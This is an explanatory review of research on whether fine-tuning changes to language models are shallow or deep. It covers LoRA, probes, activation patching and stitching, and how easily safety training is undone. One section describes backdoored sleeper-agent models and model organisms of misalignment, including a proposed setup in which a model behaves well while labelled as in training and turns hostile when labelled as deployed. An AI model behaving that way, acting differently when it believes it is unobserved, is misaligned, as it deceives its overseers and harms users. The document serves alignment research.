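# Whether behaviour changes from fine-tuning are shallow and reversible or deep and persistent

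## What fine-tuning changes, and what "shallow" and "deep" mean

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, on a smaller set of examples or rewards, to change its behaviour. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Researchers also use it to plant a bad habit in a model in order to study it. Researchers disagree about how deep these changes go. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because research groups use "deep" to describe at least five different properties. A change that is shallow in one sense can be deep in another.

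### From base model to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

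Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes pretraining as repeatedly predicting the next token in a large text collection and making small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about a governor, an executive order and the privileges of farmers under plant-breeding law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

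Practitioners call the stages that come after the base model post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with good answers and the model learns to predict those answers. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training lowers the sum

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

where p is the probability the model gives to the right token. Each token contributes its own term, so training can change the model a great deal at some positions in an answer and hardly at all at others.

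Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while limiting its drift from a fixed reference model. When a rule can check the answer, as in school mathematics, developers can base the reward on that check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly describes this stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

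Fine-tuning has usually taken much less computation than pretraining. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for RLHF, together less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. For DeepSeek R1, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at about 5 per cent of the total computation, and he expects the share in newer models to keep growing. "Fine-tuning" therefore covers very different amounts of training. It is light when it uses few examples or training steps, or changes few weights, and a finding about light fine-tuning may not hold for the heavy kind. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) restricts the term to training on a smaller dataset with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining.

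The precursor is the model as it was before the fine-tuning in question, so the term is relative to a stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. In OLMo 2 7B, the base model is the precursor of the SFT model, which is the precursor of the DPO model. The stages and their order vary. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of OLMo 3 7B skipped SFT. Base models are also trained in stages. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts before any post-training.

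### Layers, and how researchers look inside them

Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Many models with about seven billion weights have 32. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The layer adds its result to what it received. Leaving the other positions aside,

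hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where h is the vector at one position and Fₗ is whatever layer l computes. This running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and position are activations. After the last layer, a final step turns the total into probabilities for the next token. Since layers add to the stream, a contribution from an early layer stays there for later layers to use, or to cancel.

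The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property. For a yes-or-no property such as "this request is dangerous", a linear probe computes w·h + b from the activations h, with w and b learned from labelled examples, and answers yes when the result is positive. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the name "probe" for such classifiers, with one at each layer. A successful linear probe shows that the information is present in a form that a flat surface can separate, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that work from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and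 they also urge care about what the presence of information proves.

Researchers use activation patching to find out which activations a model relies on. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activations, and then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information that matters to the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of the experiment. Patching from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not tests which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching the other way tests which are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a refusal needs both a "this is dangerous" signal and a "this is a request"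 signal, removing either one breaks the refusal, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If each signal were enough by itself, restoring either would bring the refusal back, and removing only one would make no difference.

Patching of this kind moves activations between two inputs. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) moves them between two models on the same input. This technique, activation stitching, replaces a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with its precursor's, then runs the fine-tuned model's later layers on them. The swap is possible because fine-tuning leaves the number of layers and the width of the residual stream unchanged. If the old behaviour returns, either the change was in the layers before the swap or the later layers cannot overcome the precursor's activations, and the swap alone does not show which.

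### Small corrections to large matrices

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and full-weight fine-tuning may adjust every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W and trains a correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

W + BA

in place of W. Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096, which has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. That makes 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the original. (The general count, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) spells out, is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs.) The rank limits what the correction can do. A condenses 4096 incoming numbers into 16, B spreads those 16 over 4096 outgoing ones, and everything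 the correction contributes has to pass through the 16 in the middle.

B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original when training begins. Subtracting BA afterwards recovers W, but this requires the two thin matrices, not just the merged weights. The correction is not small in absolute terms. Applied to four matrices in each of 32 layers, it has 16.8 million trained numbers, exactly as many as one of the original matrices.

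### Five meanings of "shallow"

In the most literal sense, a behaviour is shallow if the layers close to the output produce it, and deep if the model computes it many layers further back. Sharma and Trivedi use this sense when they stitch at one layer after another to see how far back training has reached. Developers can also force a change to be shallow in this sense by freezing all but the top layers. Hu and colleagues include a baseline that trains only the last two. Without such freezing, the layers whose weights changed need not be the ones that produce the behaviour.

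*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measures depth in tokens. It calls safety training shallow if it changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, enough to produce a basic refusal, and deep if the model can still recover after an answer has begun badly. To measure this, the paper compares the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with the precursor's at each token of the same text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses "shallow" in the same way. Token depth is independent of layer depth, since the model runs through all its layers for every token it writes.

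A third measure is the size or rank of the change to the weights. A rank-16 change is shallow by construction when measured by rank, however much it alters behaviour.

A change can also be called shallow if the old ability survives intact underneath it. The behaviour has then been suppressed and can come back easily, whereas a model would have to relearn a behaviour that had been removed. Jain and colleagues treat an ability from pretraining as a function f and ask whether fine-tuning deletes it or merely adds a small transformation g on top, giving g(f(x)). They call g a "wrapper", and they usually found one in the artificial tasks they built. The superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023 is a related but broader claim that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use. Lambert accepts that a few thousand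 examples can substantially change a model's manner, but he rejects the hypothesis as a general account because reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to reason at length and so do better on a wide range of problems. He thinks the similar view that post-training draws out what the base model already contains is likely to hold only for lighter training recipes.

Finally, "shallow" can mean that later training easily undoes the change. A change that resists later training is durable. Durability depends on whether that training targets the behaviour or is untargeted, as when a company teaches a safety-trained model to summarise invoices. Easy reversal is reasonable evidence that the old ability was intact, but not proof, though researchers often treat it as proof. Jain and colleagues speak of "reviving" a capability when it returns after a few training steps. However, a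 model with strong general skills might relearn a lost ability quickly, and an intact ability might stay hidden because its suppression is very hard to undo.

### One refusal, measured five ways

The same change can be shallow by some measures and deep by others, as an invented example shows. A company wants its 32-layer chat model to refuse requests for phishing emails. It trains a rank-16 correction in every layer on a few hundred refusals, each of which opens with "I can't help with that". The correction has less than 1 per cent as many numbers as the matrices it modifies, so the change is shallow in weights. Patching indicates that whether the model refuses is determined at about layer 9, with 23 layers still to come before the output, so the change is fairly deep in layers. It is shallow in tokens, because if an answer begins in some other way, the model continues much as it would have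 before the training. The model also retains its ability to write phishing emails. The refusals persist after another month of training on customer-service transcripts, which contain no such requests, so the change is deep as measured by its resistance to untargeted training.

These findings are compatible. A small correction in an early layer can change everything the later layers compute. The refusal's durability depends on whether new training happens to affect the weights and activations it relies on, which the size of the original correction doesn't determine. If the company had added example answers that start badly and then turn back into a refusal, it might have extended the change to later tokens while leaving the other four measurements roughly the same. So a claim that safety training is shallow means little unless we know which measurement it is based on.

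### Why the answer matters in both directions

Safety training offers weak protection if it is shallow, meaning that later training or a small intervention inside the model undoes it. This is most worrying for open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. Customers who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose may also unintentionally remove its safeguards.

The same fact is welcome when the behaviour is unwanted. Training can instil bad habits by accident, and attackers can add them deliberately. Developers would much prefer such habits to be shallow, with the precursor's sound behaviour still available. Sharma and Trivedi present stitching both as a way to expose weak safeguards and as a way to repair damaged models. Developers face an awkward choice, because a training method that makes good behaviour deeper may also deepen a bad habit already in the model. The problem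 would be worse if habits that are harder to remove were also harder to detect.

### Backdoors and model organisms

The hardest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In Sleeper Agents (2024), for example, one trigger was the year stated in the prompt. Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger, so a developer who seems to have trained one away cannot be sure it is gone.

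Researchers get round this by deliberately training models to have a known bad behaviour that others can study. These are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, set out the programme. It argued that the field had almost no strong evidence about the failures researchers feared most, such as a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue some other aim afterwards. In one proposed test, the experimenters instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, label each input as training or deployment, and reward the model for helpful and harmless answers throughout training. They then switch the label to deployment and see what the model does. The model also has a scratchpad for its reasoning, which the experimenters can read but remove before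 any answer goes to the scorer.

With a model like this, a researcher can check whether a detection method gives the right answer and whether a repair removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. Model organisms can be simple. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* presents a set of models fine-tuned on narrow harmful datasets. They behave badly well outside the narrow subject of their training, which is called emergent misalignment, and some have only half a billion weights.

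How closely such models resemble the real danger is debatable. The Anthropic post ranks demonstrations by realism. Models that misbehave because someone trained or prompted them to rank lowest, and prove only that the behaviour is possible. Models that develop it under favourable conditions or in ordinary training rank higher, and those that develop it although their developers trained against it rank highest. This ranking matters for questions of depth because a habit that a researcher plants in an afternoon with a low-rank correction may be embedded in a model quite differently from one that formed over months of heavy reinforcement learning. The ease of removing the first is therefore weak evidence about the second.

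## Whether fine-tuning replaces abilities or covers them

In this section, a change in behaviour is shallow if the old ability remains intact beneath it, and deep if the ability itself has changed. Most of the evidence on light fine-tuning suggests shallow changes, in which training alters how the model uses abilities it learned in pretraining. There is less evidence on heavy post-training, and some of it suggests deep changes.

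### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, a small set of examples should be enough to turn it into an assistant. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, taking 750 from community websites and writing most of the rest themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65 per cent of the time. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

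This support is weaker than it looks. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will have a large effect, but they could have one even if more training would add something new. The results were also less impressive for safety than for style. The training set had 13 examples of harmful or hostile requests, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing the tokens that aligned and base models choose. They had an aligned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. Over 1,000 examples with Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the two models agreed on the top token at 77.7 per cent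 of positions, and the aligned model's token was in the base model's top three at 92.2 per cent. In three pairs of models, only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the models differed less later in the answer.

So the change is shallow when measured by tokens, but the base model was always reading text the aligned model had already written. A text predictor can easily continue an answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The". The figures don't measure how often the base model would have produced such an answer alone, and one "cannot" near the start can determine everything after it. Lin and colleagues partly met this objection by leaving the weights unchanged and putting three well-chosen examples and some instructions in the prompt. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or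 beat some fine-tuned versions, so they evidently had the knowledge needed for those questions. Whether a fine-tuned model keeps abilities it no longer shows is a separate question, and answering it requires examining the model's internals.

### Wrappers in models that count letters

Jain and colleagues made this question tractable by using models whose abilities they knew exactly. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, to build a three-layer model that counts the letter a in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count b instead. For some of the training sets, they chose strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number. A model can answer correctly on such data by counting a's as before and adding that number. In g(f(x)), the old count is f and the addition is g, the wrapper.

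A compiled ability might not behave like a learned one, so they repeated the experiment on small, three-million-weight models that had learned to count from strings produced by an artificial grammar. In one setting, 99.9 per cent of the counting questions in pretraining were about a's and 0.1 per cent were about b's. They then fine-tuned the model on strings that always had one more b than a. After about 10,000 steps, it counted b's perfectly on strings with this fixed difference and got none right on strings without it. Its accuracy at counting a's had fallen from 100 to 17.5 per cent. Anyone who saw only the outputs on strings with the fixed difference would conclude that one ability had replaced another.

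Two checks inside such models suggested that the old ability survived fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues estimated which neurons most impaired performance on the old task, counting a's, and deleted them. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the counting and reduced accuracy on the new task. Deletion can hardly teach a model to count, so the counting mechanism must still have been there. The researchers also trained linear probes on the residual stream after each layer. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of a's about as well as they did in the model before fine-tuning.

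Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned the model back to its original task. If the precursor's training data had included many b's, the model recovered its old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had included few, recovery took about 3,000. A control model that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps, and a larger learning rate, to learn to count a's. The phrase "only a few gradient steps" in the paper's abstract understates these figures. When b's were rare, recovery took only a third fewer steps than the control needed, which on its own is modest evidence that the ability was intact. The pruning and probing results are stronger evidence.

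They also gave the model three instruction tokens for the same counting task and fine-tuned it with only one of them. If b's had been common in pretraining, fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token, but the model still counted a's perfectly when the prompt contained either of the other two.

In their experiment closest to ordinary language, the researchers used models with 91 million weights, trained on children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. The fairest comparison is between two models that both wrote twists in 12 per cent of their stories at the start of this last stage. The first had learned to write twists and then been trained not to, while the second had never seen any. After 30 steps, the first wrote twists in 56 per cent of its stories and the second in 31 per cent. After 3,000 steps,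 the figures were 75 and 81 per cent. The first model improved faster initially, as would be expected if its ability were intact, but the second caught up.

### When the wrapper does not form

Whether fine-tuning replaced an ability or covered it depended on the learning rate, the data, and what the model could already do before fine-tuning. The table gives the grammar models' accuracy on ordinary, unrigged strings after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to count b's.

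| Questions about a in pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Learning rate | Counting a: before → after | Counting b: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | rigged | 0.00001 | 100 → 17.5 | 27.1 → 0 |
| 99.9% | unrigged | 0.000001 | 100 → 29 | 27.1 → 51.8 |
| 99.9% | unrigged | 0.00001 | 100 → 10.2 | 27.1 → 99.8 |
| 50% | unrigged | 0.00001 | 100 → 97.5 | 99.9 → 100 |
| 50% | unrigged | 0.0001 | 99.9 → 14.7 | 99.9 → 100 |

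In the third row, the model could not use the shortcut and learned to count b's properly, so fine-tuning gave it a new or nearly new ability. In the fourth row, the precursor could already count both letters, so the model had little to learn and still showed the old skill. The accuracies in the table are measured from outputs, so a low accuracy does not prove that the ability is gone. But the probes also did worse when the precursor had seen few b's and Jain and colleagues used the higher of their two main learning rates.

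They found their clearest case of real damage in the compiled models. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1, the highest they tried, further training at a lower rate failed to restore the original ability to count. The safe rate also varies between models. In a compiled model that sorted letters to find the fifth largest, a rate of 0.001 already distorted the sorting, and only 0.0001 preserved it.

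### Toxic text in GPT-2 and boxes in Llama

Natural language models give a similar picture with some complications. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less abusive. Their analysis starts from the fact that each multilayer perceptron adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the residual stream,

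m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are part of the model's weights, while each multiplier m depends on how well the current activations match a paired "key" vector. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked out the 128 stored vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of them raised the probability of insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the activations at the last layer cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

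DPO cut the score further, to 0.208, yet it hardly changed the toxic vectors or any other weights. Every block of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. The multipliers on the toxic vectors fell because tiny changes throughout the network added up to a shift in the residual stream, which then no longer matched the keys that switch those vectors on. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors. The wrapper in the letter-counting models was confined to a handful of neurons, but this bypass shows that a wrapper can also consist of small changes spread over many layers.

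Lee and colleagues generated the toxic half of their training pairs by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they later used in the analysis. DPO may therefore have learned to avoid the probe's direction in particular, which might have made the result neater. GPT-2 is also tiny by present standards.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied an ability that fine-tuning improves. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F") and then ask what one box contains. Llama-7B gets 66 per cent right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full-weight training, get 82 per cent, though neither was fine-tuned on the box task.

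The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads that reproduce Llama-7B's full performance with all the others disabled. These heads pass along the position of the right box in the text, and the last group uses that position to fetch the object. The same heads recover 97 per cent of the performance of Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations, and 88 to 89 per cent of the arithmetic models' performance. Prakash and colleagues also moved activations from the fine-tuned models into the original, a method related to activation stitching, and the original improved. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism.

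That description fits Vicuna reasonably well, since it was hardly better than the original model at the task. For the arithmetic models, 88 per cent overstates the case, because most of that performance was there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised their score by 16 percentage points. The old heads alone scored 72 or 73 per cent, which accounts for 6 or 7 of those points, and the rest depended on heads outside the original set. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included almost all of the old ones. Fine-tuning had kept the old mechanism and added a good deal to it.

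### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general reason to expect shallow changes. They call it elasticity, the tendency of an aligned model to go back towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shrinking the stored text. A model of limited size that has to compress a huge dataset and a small one together saves the most space by prioritising the huge one. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that sends its resources to the metropolis before the villages.

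Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ some further data that disturbs the model. Write k for |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l for |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. With γ₁ and γ₂ as normalised measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the main theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl > 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues liken this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiff one less.

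Suppose D₁ has 10 million texts and D₂ has 10,000, so that k is 1,000, and take the constant factor to be one. If a disturbance raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, it raises the loss on alignment text by 0.1 bits per token. Over 100 tokens, these increases add up to 0.01 bits and 10 bits, which makes the pretraining passage less than 1 per cent less likely and the aligned answer about a thousand times less likely.

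The ratio in this theorem is sounder than the direction. Suppose the model is the best possible compressor of D₁ and D₂ together, and let L₁ and L₂ be its average code lengths on the two. At an optimum, a small change in the model's probabilities leaves the combined length the same to first order, so

|D₁| · ΔL₁ + |D₂| · ΔL₂ = 0

This immediately gives the factor of k, but with opposite signs for the two datasets, so one benefits when the other suffers. In the theorem, both change in the same direction, because the proof drops a term as large as the one it keeps. The paper is also inconsistent about its normalised rate. A larger value means better compression according to the definition, but worse compression according to the accompanying explanation. Which dataset suffers depends on D₃. The alignment would erode if D₃ resembled the pretraining data and would be reinforced if D₃ contained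 more examples of good behaviour.

The theorem's assumptions also differ from practice. It assumes the model trains on all three datasets at once, with each weighted by its size. In the example above, a D₃ of 100 texts would then change almost nothing, because it would be only one part in 100,000 of the data. Real fine-tuning is powerful because the model trains on the new data last and separately. Training in this order also means that an aligned model isn't at the joint optimum that the inverse proportion relies on. The proof also assumes that the three datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation. Independence seems at least as doubtful, since alignment data are written in the same languages, and about the same world, as pretraining data.

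The case for elasticity rests mainly on the experiments. To test what they call resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' outputs gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the two directions use different target texts, and the earlier copies' outputs may just be easier to predict.

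In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples lost that behaviour faster at first, then the decline levelled off. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a quick return to the pretraining distribution, followed by resistance to leaving it. But the second round of data taught the opposite behaviour, so the models may simply have been learning from the new examples. Training on text unrelated to safety or sentiment would better test whether models revert without being taught to. Any general law of elasticity also has to account for the fact that some planted backdoors survive later safety training.

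### What heavier training adds

The studies above mostly concern light fine-tuning, and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have focused on what more training can do. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier work showed only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree. It counts knowledge as superficial if a pretrained model can show it after only the output layer is trained, and school mathematics requires more than superficial knowledge by that test.

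Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the output layer is an arbitrary place to draw the line. They suggest measuring how much information a model still needs. Their measure is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T

The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a LoRA correction, so the measure puts evidence about data, weights and prompts on one scale. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, but any working program gives an upper limit. The limits found were low. Without help, the pretrained models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent.

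This supports a restricted form of the hypothesis, that for many hard tasks a little information gets a pretrained model to a good score. It may not get the model to its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, before and after its developers' own post-training. On the mathematics problems, the pretrained version scored at most 58.4 per cent with any method they tried, including full-weight fine-tuning, while the post-trained version reached 82.8. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 49.6 and 70.5. A better method might have got more out of the pretrained model, and the post-training data included training material for both tests. Even so, the 24-point gap in mathematics seems too large to come only from a change in how the model presents abilities it already had.

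Vergara-Browne and colleagues put more emphasis on a change in program size. The pretrained models needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, while the post-trained models gained little from programs larger than about a kilobyte. They take this to mean that post-training uncovers abilities the models already had. Their measure cannot establish that, because building a new ability would shorten the remaining program just as much as uncovering an existing one.

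Direct evidence about reinforcement learning is harder to find. Lambert's argument from reinforcement learning on mathematics is the most specific. The SmolLM3 comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from any one stage. It is plausible that large-scale reinforcement learning adds abilities, but these results don't isolate its effect.

If this is right, the claim that "fine-tuning only redirects what pretraining built" needs to be split into two claims, that fine-tuning adds little and that it removes little. Heavy post-training is evidence against the first, as are the arithmetic models with their 100 or so extra heads and the letter-counting model that learned to count b's. None of this shows that old abilities disappear. A long run of reinforcement learning could teach a model to prove theorems and leave its ability to write phishing emails unchanged.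 Whether fine-tuning removes abilities matters more for safety, but the best evidence on that comes from models with at most seven billion weights and comparatively light training. It is not known whether months of reinforcement learning would leave old abilities equally intact.

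## Which layers change and which carry the behaviour

Developers often freeze a model's lower layers, or add LoRA corrections only to the upper ones, because they assume that fine-tuning works mostly near the output. This section calls changes near the output "shallow" and changes in lower layers "deep". Activations usually do change most in the upper layers, but it takes separate evidence to show that those layers cause the new behaviour. Most of that evidence concerns refusal, where the answer varies with the model and the training. In most of the models tested, training either the lower or the upper layers could break refusal.

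### Where activations change most

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, carried out 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Billa recorded each model's activations on 290 fixed inputs before and after training, at seven depths from a tenth of the way up the stack to the last layer. The measure of change rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and takes the difference that remains. It is 0 if the two sets are identical apart from the rotation and √2 if they are essentially unrelated. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values,

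Δ(d) = αd + β

where d is the depth as a fraction of the stack. A positive slope α means that activations change more towards the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs in the main comparison, and the exception was close to zero (−0.03). Two of the five training set-ups make a positive slope more likely, because one gives later layers a higher learning rate and another freezes the bottom half of the model. But the slope was also positive in all 38 runs that used the same learning rate for every layer. The change was more concentrated in some models than in others. By a second measure of similarity, the last layer accounted for 98 per cent of the total change across the seven depths in GPT-2 and 47 per cent in Pythia, another small text predictor.

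Late layers might change more simply because training pushes them harder. The error signal starts at the output and travels backwards, and the layers nearest to it tend to get larger updates. Billa tested this explanation with an "equal-step" control, which rescales the update after every training step so that

‖ΔWₗ‖ / ‖Wₗ‖ = 0.001 for every layer l

Wₗ is all the weights in layer l, ΔWₗ is their change in that step, and ‖ ‖ is overall size (the square root of the sum of squares). Suppose two layers both have weights of size 50, and a training step would change the upper layer by 0.2 and the lower layer by 0.01. The control sets the size of both changes to 0.05 and keeps their directions. If larger updates fully explained the slope, it should disappear under this control.

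The table shows the slope under standard training, then under the control. The multilayer perceptron takes the attention output as its input in models with sequential layers, and takes the same input as attention in models with parallel layers. The first two objectives are to predict words and to fill in missing stretches of text. The last two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train the model to give similar vectors to two perturbed versions of the same sentence.

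| Model | Layers | Word prediction | Missing text | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
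| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

In the sequential models, the slope survived in 10 of 12 cases and often became steeper. In the parallel models, it survived clearly only when CodeGen was trained on text, though Billa counts Pythia's 0.018 as a survival in one place and not in another. The control may have partly caused the collapses under SimCSE and Barlow Twins. In text predictors, these objectives send almost no error signal to the early layers, so the control magnifies tiny updates that are mostly noise.

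The difference between the two designs did not hold in larger models. Under the control, with word prediction as the objective, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, so Pythia, the parallel model, now had the steeper slope. Billa concludes that the pattern has several causes, and that their relative importance depends on architecture, objective and scale.

Even a slope that survives the control doesn't show that late layers do more of the adapting. Since each layer adds its result to the residual stream, the change in the stream after layer l is a sum,

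Δhₗ = ΔF₁ + ΔF₂ + … + ΔFₗ

if we ignore changes to the initial token vectors. If every layer contributed an independent change of the same size, the total after 24 layers would be about five times the change after one. Equalising the updates does not remove this accumulation. It does not guarantee a positive slope either, because the stream itself also grows and Billa's measure adjusts for its size.

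The results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning changes activations most near the output. They are not evidence about which layers produce refusals, because none of the objectives was instruction tuning, RLHF or safety training. Billa also applied the control only to models with at most 1.4 billion weights.

### A claim that safety training works early

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied safety training in Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model from Google. Chopra fine-tuned one copy on 2,000 examples about refusing harmful requests, and others on logic, mathematics and the use of software tools. For the safety copy, the cosine similarity between activations before and after training was 0.998 at layer 7, 0.996 at layer 13 and 0.980 at layer 22. Chopra also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector as a combination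 of a few features from a learned set, here of 262,144. By this more sensitive measure, the similarities at the same layers were 0.898, 0.883 and 0.707. The change was largest at layer 22 by both measures, which agrees with Billa's results.

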